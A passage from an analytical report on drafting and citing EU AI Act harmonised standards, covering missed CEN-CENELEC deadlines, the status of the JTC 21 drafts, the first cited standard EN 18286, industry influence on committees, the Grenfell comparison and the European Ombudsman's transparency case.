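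AI regulators would still be in a stronger position than the German building authorities. The CPR contains no requirements for the product itself, so when the flooring standard lacked a test for emissions, the authorities had no European limit to enforce. The AI Act's duties on data and accuracy apply regardless of what the standard contains. A regulator can act against a particular recruitment system by proving that it doesn't meet those duties, though it would have to overcome the presumption of conformity and repeat the work for each system.

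The 2024 ruling gives the public a strong claim to see any AI standard once the Commission has cited it. The rejected applicant could then look up, without paying a standards institute, the test that the recruitment system passed. The Court's reasoning covers texts that are already part of EU law, not drafts or finished standards awaiting citation. People outside the committees may therefore have to pay or wait while their comments could still change the standard.

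## How AI Act standardisation has gone since 2023

CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines that the Commission set for the AI Act's harmonised standards. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management, and the Commission cited it about three months after they adopted it. The rest were still in development. In construction, finished standards accumulated because the Commission would not cite them. Most of the AI delay has come earlier, while JTC 21 was deciding what to write and drafting it.

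### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The Commission adopted its first request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. CEN and CENELEC accepted it and had until April 2025, just under two years from the request, to adopt the standards. By the Commission's averages, accepting a request and drafting a standard takes about 3.2 years. At that pace, the standards would have been ready in early August 2026, the same week the high-risk rules were due to apply (2 August), leaving no time to assess and cite them. Meeting the April 2025 deadline therefore depended on a new committee working much faster than established ones do.

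In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays. Nine months later, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) replaced the request with a new one, M/613. The new deadline, 31 August 2025, was only ten weeks away, and the two bodies had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could have arrived just days before the standards were due. The Commission had probably chosen the date much earlier, while the decision was still going through consultation.

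In September 2025 JTC 21's secretariat told national delegates that the new deadline was August 2026, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). But the decision sets the deadline at August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, lists that deadline as missed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026.

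### Where each standard stands

Both requests cover the same ten subjects, all for high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The table below starts from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list Luxembourg's standards authorities issued in July 2026. Later stages come from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and "in development" can include drafts already out for comment.

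| Subject requested | Main document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended 11 November 2026 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German public enquiry ended 7 October 2026 |
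| Accuracy | No general draft listed; prEN 18281 covers computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | No general draft listed | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Submitted to enquiry 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness are the hardest to trace. In December 2025 JTC 21 expected a joint draft on the two subjects, then numbered prEN 18229-2, to go out for public enquiry on 11 February 2026. By July the committee had reassigned that number to transparency. The Luxembourg list omits the accuracy draft, but it covers only the standards its compilers considered major, so the draft may still exist under another number. The omission is still odd, because the Act has an explicit requirement on accuracy.

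### Why drafting took so long

The people involved explain the delays differently. At JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, Commission officials attributed them largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee's secretariat stressed the subject's complexity and the time needed to reach consensus, and added that many of the experts were new to writing standards. In 2024, the JRC had already pointed to disputes over new projects and their scope.

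The starting dates support the JRC. Work on risk management began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN, more than ten months after the Commission's request. The quality management project came later. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 had recently approved it. By then, more than half of the original two years had passed.

JTC 21 spent part of that time finding out that existing international standards were unsuitable. A committee can save years by adopting an ISO or IEC text, and JTC 21 could have used ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. Smith recounts in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the Act. By September JTC 21 had also declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC, because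 of what it called the specificities of the European context, so it had to write both itself.

JTC 21 was probably right not to adopt the international risk standards, even though this delayed its work, because they focus on organisations and not on the people affected. The 2025 request rules out using an international standard as a basis unless it is compatible with the Act's definitions and aims. If JTC 21 had adopted the international texts, the Commission would have had good grounds to refuse them, as it did with construction standards that used the wrong legal concepts. The committee kept working with ISO and IEC on logging, where the mismatch mattered less.

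The Commission and the legislators share some responsibility. The committee spent its first year working towards a law that was still under negotiation. After the final text appeared in July 2024, the Commission took another eleven months to update the request to match. The ten subjects did not change, so the old request probably caused more uncertainty than wasted work. Construction committees had a far worse problem with outdated mandates.

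Standards normally record what experts already do, and the request requires them to reflect the state of the art, which it defines as what is "accepted as good practice in technology". For several of the Act's requirements, there is little accepted practice to record, and extra staff would not have changed that. A committee on roof membranes can usually start from tests that laboratories already run, whereas a committee on bias first has to decide which of several conflicting measures of fairness a recruitment system should meet, a question researchers have not settled. The JRC also found that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

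Experts are in short supply, more for drafting standards than for commenting on them. In December 2025 the newsletter asked for more contributions to the draft on datasets, while the group working on risk management was dealing with more than 400 "reconsideration requests". The European Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI standards, and such grants can pay for outside experts where a committee lacks expertise.

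JTC 21 also spread its effort widely. In July 2026 it had 35 documents in development, many on subjects the Commission had not requested. The working group responsible for human oversight and transparency had written a standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists, which was published in 2026, before any of the standards on oversight or transparency. Different people may have worked on the ethicist standard, but it still took up meeting time and comment rounds.

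### The October 2025 shortcuts

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, intervened twice that autumn. On 30 September 2025 they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

The second set of measures, agreed between 14 and 16 October, went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the main one. JTC 21 was to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee, which would finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual formal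 vote.

ETUC reported in November 2025 that some experts in the working groups had objected and that the committee's chair had drawn up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. The newsletter does not specify those concerns. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, and a tension between working quickly and reaching broad consensus.

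CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that every draft would still go through public enquiry, where all national members can comment and vote. This partly answers the objection, because a small group cannot force a text through against the national institutes. But standards committees also reach consensus by arguing over the wording while it can still change, and under the new arrangement most members would see the six drafts only when they were nearly finished. A national institute that disliked one paragraph on bias would have to decide whether to vote against the whole standard when it was already late.

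The treatment of comments is more worrying than the small group. If the formal vote is skipped, CEN-CENELEC will address comments from the enquiry "in the next version of the standards". If a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that the bias test ignores shortlisting rates, and enough national institutes agreed but still voted yes, the first edition could be published with the fault. The ordinary rules also give committees a reason to put off corrections, since they can normally skip the formal vote only if the technical content has not changed. JTC 21 may still correct some faults before publication, because the calendar it presented in November 2025 set aside short, fixed periods for resolving comments.

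There is good reason to worry about leaving faults for a second edition, because in construction, old editions stayed in force when updates were refused. Committees tend to lose urgency once a first edition exists, and the people who promised to fix a fault may have left by then.

The shortcuts did not keep the drafts on schedule. In December 2025 JTC 21 expected a draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight to go out for enquiry on 23 January 2026. It later split the draft into three parts, and DIN published the part on human oversight for comment on 7 August. The risk management group hoped to finish its draft by mid-December 2025, but the earliest version in DIN's catalogue is dated June 2026. The drafts might have been even later without the shortcuts, but CEN and CENELEC will almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 target for most of the requested standards.

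### New dates for the high-risk rules

By late 2025 the Commission had accepted that the high-risk rules could not sensibly start on time. On 19 November it proposed to tie their start to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. Legislators instead set fixed dates in Regulation 2026/1744, with the rules starting on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

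The *Official Journal* dates the regulation 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied. The European Parliament's research service says it was adopted on 29 May, but that cannot be right, because a text from the Council of the EU (2026) records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

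In the recitals, the European Union attributes the postponement to late standards, missing guidance, the lack of common specifications (rules the Commission could have written itself) and the slow appointment of national authorities. Late standards come first in the list but account for only part of the postponement.

Fixed dates let companies plan, but they remove the protection that the Commission's proposal offered. If the standard on bias is still missing in December 2027, the provider of a new recruitment system will have to comply without it. For existing systems, the regulation clarifies that a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. Late standards will therefore cause the most difficulty for new systems and those that change often.

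The same regulation adds to the work already waiting. Under it, the Commission is to request further documents for companies that must follow both the AI Act and another product law, such as one on medical devices. These documents are to build on the harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, but there has been only one citation so far. The same small pool of experts would probably have to do much of the drafting.

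### The first citation

EN 18286:2026 describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, which is the set of procedures and records a provider uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The working group unanimously agreed the draft standard on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began the meeting that produced the shortcuts. The ordinary process therefore produced the text that went to enquiry, so the standard's success is not evidence for or against the small drafting group.

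The public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it 94 days later, on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The British edition appeared on 23 July, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) followed a week later, so the citation came eleven or twelve weeks after publication. Submitting a finished standard and getting it cited takes 1.2 years on average.

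The Parliament's research service updated its timeline a week after the citation and did not mention any restriction on it, but a summary that short could have left one out.

BSI had already advertised the standard in July as "providing presumption of conformity" with the Act, almost three months before the Commission cited it. The consumer organisation ANEC welcomed the text in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) but noted that the citation was still to come. Buyers may also be confused because CEN and CENELEC have put ISO/IEC 42001 out for adoption as a European standard. If it is adopted, a company could hold a certificate for a European AI management standard that carries no presumption of conformity with the Act.

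EN 18286 took 3.1 years from the first request to adoption, almost exactly the average for harmonised standards. It was cited 3.4 years after the request, about a year sooner than average. The committee's first standard was therefore late for the AI Act's timetable but on time by the usual pace of European standardisation.

### Has the Commission refused anything?

The Commission has not refused to cite any AI standard, but it has assessed only one finished text. It has also sent back at least one draft, on cybersecurity, which deals with attacks such as planting false examples in training data or crafting inputs that make a model fail. Officials reviewed that draft in late 2025 and listed improvements it would need before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team began what the newsletter called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise", and the text reached public enquiry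 in May 2026. According to the project record, the enquiry had been due on 27 August 2025, four days before the Commission's deadline for the finished standard.

The same disagreement would probably have counted as a refusal in construction, where committees mostly sought outside opinions late. For AI, the Commission decided to do the assessment itself, using the AI Office and the JRC, and to check every requested standard before the enquiry. In a reply that the European Ombudsman dates to 12 February 2026, the Commission said that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Seven officials were also registered as observers in JTC 21.

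Early checks turn possible refusals into delays. This is a clear improvement for companies, because they don't invest in following a published standard that is then refused. But it also means that a count of refusals will understate how often the Commission and the committee disagree. Drafts that depart from the law were expected to be refused by the Commission, but so far they have only been delayed.

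Prompt citation could also reflect pressure to be lenient. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission is to have support measures ready in time, and refusing citation in 2027 would embarrass it after it had advised on the text for years. Nothing in the record shows that the Commission lowered its standards for EN 18286, but either a good text or a lenient assessment would explain the prompt citation.

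One favourable case is weak evidence about the difficult subjects. A quality management standard can require the recruitment provider to have a written procedure for testing its system and to keep the results, without settling which error rates to compare or how large a gap between men and women is too large. EN 18286 also does not exempt a face-recognition provider from outside assessment, because that exemption depends on cited standards for the requirements on the system itself.

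The risk management draft also seems to leave the hardest choice, which risks are acceptable, to the provider. It requires providers to set objective criteria for this but, according to DIN's summary, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This fits the JRC's view that standards cannot set thresholds for every system. But the Commission asked in its request for "objectively verifiable criteria" for checking compliance, where applicable, and officials could reasonably argue that criteria written by the provider do not meet that description.

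Bias seems the most likely subject of a dispute. According to the December 2025 newsletter, the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The Act covers bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the provider considers it unwanted. If the final text lets a recruitment company decide which bias counts as unwanted, the Commission would have a stronger reason to refuse the standard than it had for many construction standards. The working group may have changed the wording since the newsletter.

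### What the first standard's pace implies

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was adopted 171 days after its enquiry ended and cited after 265. At that pace, the human oversight standard would be cited around the end of June 2027 and the risk management standard in early August, four months before the Annex III rules apply in December. A draft whose enquiry ends after mid-March 2027 would not be cited in time. These estimates use German enquiry dates and are probably optimistic, because few of the remaining drafts are likely to have the unanimous support that EN 18286 had.

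If the Commission keeps taking about three months to assess standards, CEN and CENELEC could adopt them as late as the end of August 2027 and still have them cited before the rules start. With the 0.9-year average for assessment, the cut-off would have been about January. The quick citation has improved the prospects for the standards already at enquiry much more than for those on bias and datasets.

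The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. Even if the human oversight and risk management standards progressed as fast as EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would adopt them after that date, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request or replace it again. In construction, letting requests go out of date caused years of trouble. Extending a request is much simpler than agreeing on a test for bias, but the Commission took nine months to replace the last one after the first formal warning of delay.

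## Who writes the standards and how far industry shapes them

Companies supply many of the experts who write European standards, and they have several ways to steer the text. Outsiders can rarely tell how often they succeed, because the committees' working papers are confidential. There is even less evidence on whether companies' influence makes the standards less protective. The best-documented case of manufacturers abusing product tests, the one behind the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, mainly involved British tests and misleading claims about results. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission supervises the AI standards, but asked for more transparency.

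Attendance counts do not show who wins the arguments, because companies often disagree with each other. Makers of stone wool gain from a strict fire test because their product does not burn, while makers of plastic foam, which does burn, would rather avoid one. A company can also get its way without making a standard less safe. It may win a dispute over the format of a log file, or secure a demanding rule that keeps a cheaper rival out of the market.

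### How a company can steer a standard

The simplest way to influence a standard is to pay for an expert's time. An expert who spends one day a week on a standard for three years works about 140 days on it, and travel and membership fees add to the cost. A large company can recover this cost from its sales, but a start-up with ten staff will struggle to, and a charity has no sales to recover it from. EU grants offset most of the costs of the main consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations, but the European Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of participation still hold them back.

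Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage. If a company's expert offers JTC 21 a bias test that compares error rates and ignores shortlisting rates, a consumer group that wants both has to spot the gap, write a replacement and win support for it, while the company only has to defend the existing text. ECOS (2025), the environmental coalition, wants any group that prepares an early draft to follow the usual rules on inclusion and transparency, and wants the committee to adopt such a draft as its working text only if all the stakeholders involved agree. The small drafting group that CEN and CENELEC set up for JTC 21's most delayed standards raises the same concern.

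The scope of a standard can decide which products reach the market easily. CEN declined to write a standard for alkali-activated cement, so makers of conventional cement did not face a competitor with an equally easy route to the CE mark. That outcome is consistent with established producers protecting their position, but no published voting record shows that they did. The system's delays also hurt some established producers. LafargeHolcim, for example, spent years waiting for a harmonised standard that would cover its low-clinker cements.

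Industry influence is hardest for outsiders to notice in the choice of test method. EU law limits the tar and nicotine that cigarettes give off, and laboratories measure both with a smoking machine under ISO methods. The machine leaves the ventilation holes in the filter open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. The machine can therefore record much less than a smoker inhales, which can make a limit that looks strict easy to meet.

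Finally, companies can influence the national vote. Each national standards institute runs a "mirror committee" that follows European or international work and decides the country's position. According to ETUC (2024), two Dutch public agencies responsible for health and product safety left the mirror committee on tobacco in 2018 because the tobacco industry, which held eight of the ten seats, had repeatedly outvoted them. ETUC also reports that trade unions paid to join the Belgian and German mirror committees on aircraft cabin air quality between 2018 and 2022, and that the aviation industry outvoted them too.

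ETUC was arguing for reform and had reason to choose bad cases, and the tobacco committee followed ISO's work, not a harmonised standard. But the cases show how national voting can magnify a majority. If an industry holds 60% of the seats in every mirror committee and each committee decides by majority, the industry can win every national vote. No national vote then represents the other 40% of members at European level. Seeking consensus before voting reduces this effect, but did not prevent it in these cases.

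### Who sits on construction committees

There is no public count of construction committee members by employer. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the bodies taking part in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many members of the cement or insulation committees work for producers.

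Limited evidence suggests that manufacturers are prominent in technical committees on their products, as one would expect. For example, a Tata Steel employee led CEN-CENELEC's working group on construction strategy. CEN and CENELEC also report to the Commission each year on how their national members represent small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. Much of the information in the 2024 edition (CENELEC, 2025) was self-reported by those members in an online survey.

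EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in representing interests that are easily left out of standardisation. ANEC represents consumers, ECOS the environment, ETUC workers, and SBS small and medium-sized firms. The EU pays for much of their work. According to the European Commission, their average yearly grants for standardisation in all fields are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS.

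Together that is about €4.2 million a year for work that covers toys, machinery, construction, AI and much else, so the organisations have to choose which committees to send an expert to. SBS also represents businesses, and more seats for small firms do not necessarily mean more protection for the people who use the product. A small manufacturer may need a cheaper test even when a large one might be able to afford a better one.

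Companies helped write the construction product standards that the Commission refused to cite, so their influence over the drafts did not extend to citation. The construction record therefore offers little evidence that industry controls the whole process.

The missing emissions test for wood flooring is the clearest sign of weak protection, but it does not show who was responsible either. Makers of wood-based panels welcomed the judgment that kept national tests out, so they benefited from the gap. That does not show they created it, because agreeing on a European method for measuring chemicals in indoor air is difficult anyway.

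### What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found

A fire on 14 June 2017 at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The building's recently installed cladding and insulation could burn. The public inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2024) concluded that one very significant reason these materials were used was "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold them. Some of the tests on these products were British and some European.

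| Company and product | Test | Origin | What the Inquiry found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arconic, Reynobond 55 PE cladding panels | Reaction to fire, classified under EN 13501-1 | European | Arconic concealed results showing that the panel was much more dangerous when folded into a "cassette" than when riveted flat |
| Celotex, RS5000 insulation | BS 8414, a fire test on a large model wall | British | Celotex passed in 2014 with fire-resisting boards at critical points in the wall, and the test report left them out |
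| Kingspan, K15 insulation | BS 8414 | British | Kingspan kept relying on a single test from 2005 after changing the product and after later tests had gone disastrously |

Arconic's panel had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. By early 2005 the company had poor fire test results for the cassette version, the type later used on Grenfell Tower. It withheld them from the British Board of Agrément, a certification body whose 2008 certificate helped to sell the panel in Britain.

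The European test showed that the cassette version of the panel performed badly. But it also helped to hide the danger, because the riveted version, with the same plastic core, at first achieved class B, the third of seven grades and normally the highest for a combustible product. After more tests in 2013, Arconic decided that it could claim only class E for either version, but it did not tell its British customers. A better rule could have required manufacturers to test and disclose the version they sold.

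In the Celotex case, both the test and the laboratory were British. The Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, was complicit in the use of the extra boards. Both BRE and the British Board of Agrément depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products they examined. The Inquiry criticised the Board for being willing to accommodate its customers.

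The British government was responsible for the official guidance, Approved Document B. The guidance accepted either a British rating called Class 0 or European class B for the outer surface of tall buildings. Class 0 depended on small-scale tests of how a surface burns, so a panel with a thin aluminium face could do well despite its plastic core. In 2001 the government had commissioned a large-scale test in which panels of this type burned violently, but it did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. The Inquiry found that officials were well aware of the danger by 2016 and still failed to act.

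Grenfell is strong evidence that manufacturers may exploit a test when they choose what to submit and disclose, and that a laboratory may help them. It is weak evidence that manufacturers capture the committees that write European standards, because the main failures concerned honesty, certification and government guidance, and most of the institutions involved were British.

The comparison with AI is therefore closest at the testing stage. A recruitment provider could test its system on several groups of applicants and report only the results for the group on which it looks fair. A standard could prevent this by specifying how to choose the test group and requiring the provider to keep every result. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems, so often no outside laboratory will be involved that could notice a missing result or be persuaded to omit one.

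### Who sits on JTC 21

The best-known count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group argued that standards bodies working on AI are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The membership list on the committee's online platform gives the national institute that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so the group had to identify people and their affiliations itself.

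*Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), a Euronews article, reports that the campaigners identified 143 members and placed 55% of them in companies or consultancies. The shares for academia and civil society come from the campaigners' questions to the European Commission (2025). The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of people, and its last row is the remainder.

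| Group | Share | People, out of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | 79 |
| Academia | 16% | 23 |
| Civil society | 9% | 13 |
| Everyone else | 20% | 28 |

JTC 21's own inclusiveness group seems to have found the opposite. It sent members a questionnaire on 14 March 2025, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate. If company experts were less likely to answer, the results would understate their share.

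Both majorities could be real, because the two counts may classify consultants differently. The campaigners could have counted a self-employed consultant with companies and consultancies, while the same person could appear among the independents in the questionnaire. Reclassifying only eight such people would turn the 55% majority into a minority. A consultant's clients matter as much as the label, so one who advises a large software company should not count as the same kind of participant as one who advises a trade union.

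Neither count shows who writes the text or chairs the meetings. SBS, an organisation for small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which produced the first cited AI standard. ETUC has led the inclusiveness group since the start, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias, are also active. ECOS mostly observes. Civil society is more involved than campaigners suggest when they describe a closed industry process, but 13 people across all the working groups cannot follow every draft closely.

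### What smaller companies and civil society say

For *European AI standards* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*, 2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 companies about the AI Act's standards. They found that start-ups and other small providers had trouble finding the money and staff to take part in writing them, which left larger companies and consultancies with more influence. Small providers also worried they would have too little time to implement the finished standards.

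Interviews are a good way to find out why a start-up stays away, but they are less useful for judging whether its absence changed a particular clause. Twenty-three companies are also too few to measure how common the problem is, and companies that have to comply with the standards have an interest in asking for more time and support. But the explanation is plausible, because sending an expert costs a small company as much as a large one.

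Civil society groups make the same complaint about access and another about authority. In its press release *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of preferring "lightweight and difficult-to-enforce rules" to fundamental rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises a similar concern, that JTC 21's standards may put the interests of the large companies the Act is meant to regulate ahead of those of citizens and small firms.

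In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposed that EU law should bar standards bodies from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. Better representation on committees would not satisfy that demand, because even a perfectly balanced committee would still be deciding how much unfairness a recruitment system may show. But if the committee left that question open, the provider would have to answer it unless legislators or the Commission did so first.

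### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It had first put questions to the Commission in December 2024 and met officials in January 2025. On 12 May it sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned and asked who employs JTC 21's experts. It also asked for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects, which drafts the risk and quality management standards.

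The campaigners complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, before they had an answer to that request. They argued that because cited standards are part of EU law, the Commission must ensure that the process of writing them is open and accountable. They wanted it to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. They based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

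The Commission answered the document request on 28 August. It said the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The campaigners could have asked for a review but did not.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect internal documents, including any list of members' affiliations. She observed that JTC 21 would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

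In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission called the quotation incomplete and accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the finished standards. It maintained that the standards bodies decide the technical content, and that it could not interfere as long as the standard met the legal requirements. It also defended industry's prominence, arguing that drafting requires technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

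The Commission argued that the 2024 court ruling on public access did not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The documents are also stored on a platform owned by CEN and ISO. Five officials from the AI Office's compliance unit and a few others can log in, but the Commission did not consider itself to hold the documents they can read there. On that view, it can use the documents to supervise the committee without having any to release to people who request them.

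The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that develop AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy that rule, but it doesn't justify keeping employers' names secret, since experts can disclose their employer and still take part. The Commission added that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing drafts could reduce sales of standards, but publishing a list of employers seems unlikely to.

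The reply satisfied Anjinho on several points, including how the Commission monitors JTC 21, but left the question of transparency unresolved. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She read the ruling more cautiously than the Commission did. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

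Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary of the decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave finished standards a "meaningful substantive review" and was working to increase civil society participation. But Anjinho stressed the importance of transparency for measures that play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome on 27 November.

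The decision supports the Commission with an independent finding, based on an inspection of internal documents, that supervision of JTC 21 is real. It also confirms the campaigners' view that secrecy is a legitimate concern. It does not settle whether industry has too much influence, because the Ombudsman judges EU institutions and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which had finished reviewing only one AI standard when she closed the case.

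### How well the defence of industry's role holds up

Defenders of the system argue that companies have the necessary knowledge, that consensus prevents any group from dominating, and that the Commission checks the result. The argument about knowledge is the most convincing. JTC 21 has been short of experts throughout, and a committee without people who build AI systems would probably write tests that nobody could run. But knowing how a recruitment system works does not settle how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. Companies' expertise justifies including them on the committee, but it gives them no special claim to decide that question.

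Consensus offers real but uneven protection. In standards work, it means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, even if not everyone agrees. The working group on quality management approved its draft unanimously, and ANEC welcomed the resulting standard, so company and consumer experts can evidently agree. Consensus can offer less protection when one industry holds nearly all the seats, as on the Dutch tobacco committee.

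The need for consensus also makes a strict rule easier to block than to pass. If the experts cannot agree on an acceptable error rate, they can still agree to let each provider choose its own. That may be why the risk management draft lets providers set their own acceptable risk levels, although the JRC's doubts about universal thresholds explain it equally well. Blocking also has a downside for companies, since a late standard leaves them without the presumption of conformity.

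The Commission's check is the safeguard with the best record. It stopped faulty construction standards and found problems in the AI standards while they were still drafts. When officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, they were mainly concerned with the requirements' level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In the final review, the Commission will use a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and their tests to be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance with the law.

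It is less certain that this would catch a lenient test. A bias test that ignored shortlisting rates could be clear, reproducible and easy to verify, and the Commission's fault categories for construction standards did not include lenient tests. The AI Office's technical staff should be better able to catch one, provided they are willing to delay a standard that companies need.

Better records of the drafting would help establish how much influence companies have. According to ETUC's newsletter, ongoing projects are confidential, and anyone who wants details has to approach a national standards institute. If CEN and CENELEC published each comment on a draft with the commenter's employer, any relevant clients and the committee's response, readers could find out who proposed that the dataset standard should cover bias "unwanted by the AI Provider", who objected, and why the committee kept or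 changed the wording.

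## How lawmakers responded: deadlines and specifications written by the Commission

EU lawmakers replaced the CPR in 2024, and their changes show what they thought had failed. The new law gives the Commission six months to assess a finished standard, lets it approve a standard in part, and allows it to write the technical rules itself if the standards bodies do not deliver. The AI Act has a similar fallback, but the Commission does not appear to have used it, although CEN and CENELEC missed both their deadlines. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation for all sectors, but it will probably come too late to help the first AI standards.

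The limits that the final construction law places on the Commission are its most telling part, because the Commission wrote the first draft and had reason to blame others for the backlog.

### What the 2024 construction law changed

In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3110* (2024), legislators blamed the "underperformance" of the old framework, including in the development of standards. Under Article 5, the standards bodies still draft the standards, and the Commission has six months to assess each finished standard after they submit it. The Commission must send its written reasons and a list of any deficiencies to the standards body and to an expert group that includes the member states.

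The general rules in Regulation 1025/2012 set no time limit for the Commission's assessment, which takes about eleven months on average. Legislators evidently held the Commission responsible for some of the delay, although it had denied causing most of it. But Article 5 sets no consequence for a late assessment.

If a standard passes, the Commission adopts an implementing act that makes it mandatory. Manufacturers may use the standard from that day and must normally use it a year later.

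The Commission can also make a standard mandatory "with restrictions". For example, if a draft on fire alarm sounders contains a good loudness test and a misplaced packaging rule, the Commission can now approve the test and exclude the rule. Misplaced requirements affected 28.5% of the refused standards, so this power might have let the Commission approve some of them, though not those where the test itself was faulty.

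Committees also had many standards rejected because they set classes or minimum levels without permission. Under the new law, the Commission can ask committees to propose such levels, but it decides on them itself in a delegated act and may depart from the proposal. For example, a committee could propose that every sounder reach 90 decibels, but the Commission would be responsible for the number. The AI Act does not divide the work this way, so the committee or the provider decides how large a gap between men and women is acceptable in a recruitment system.

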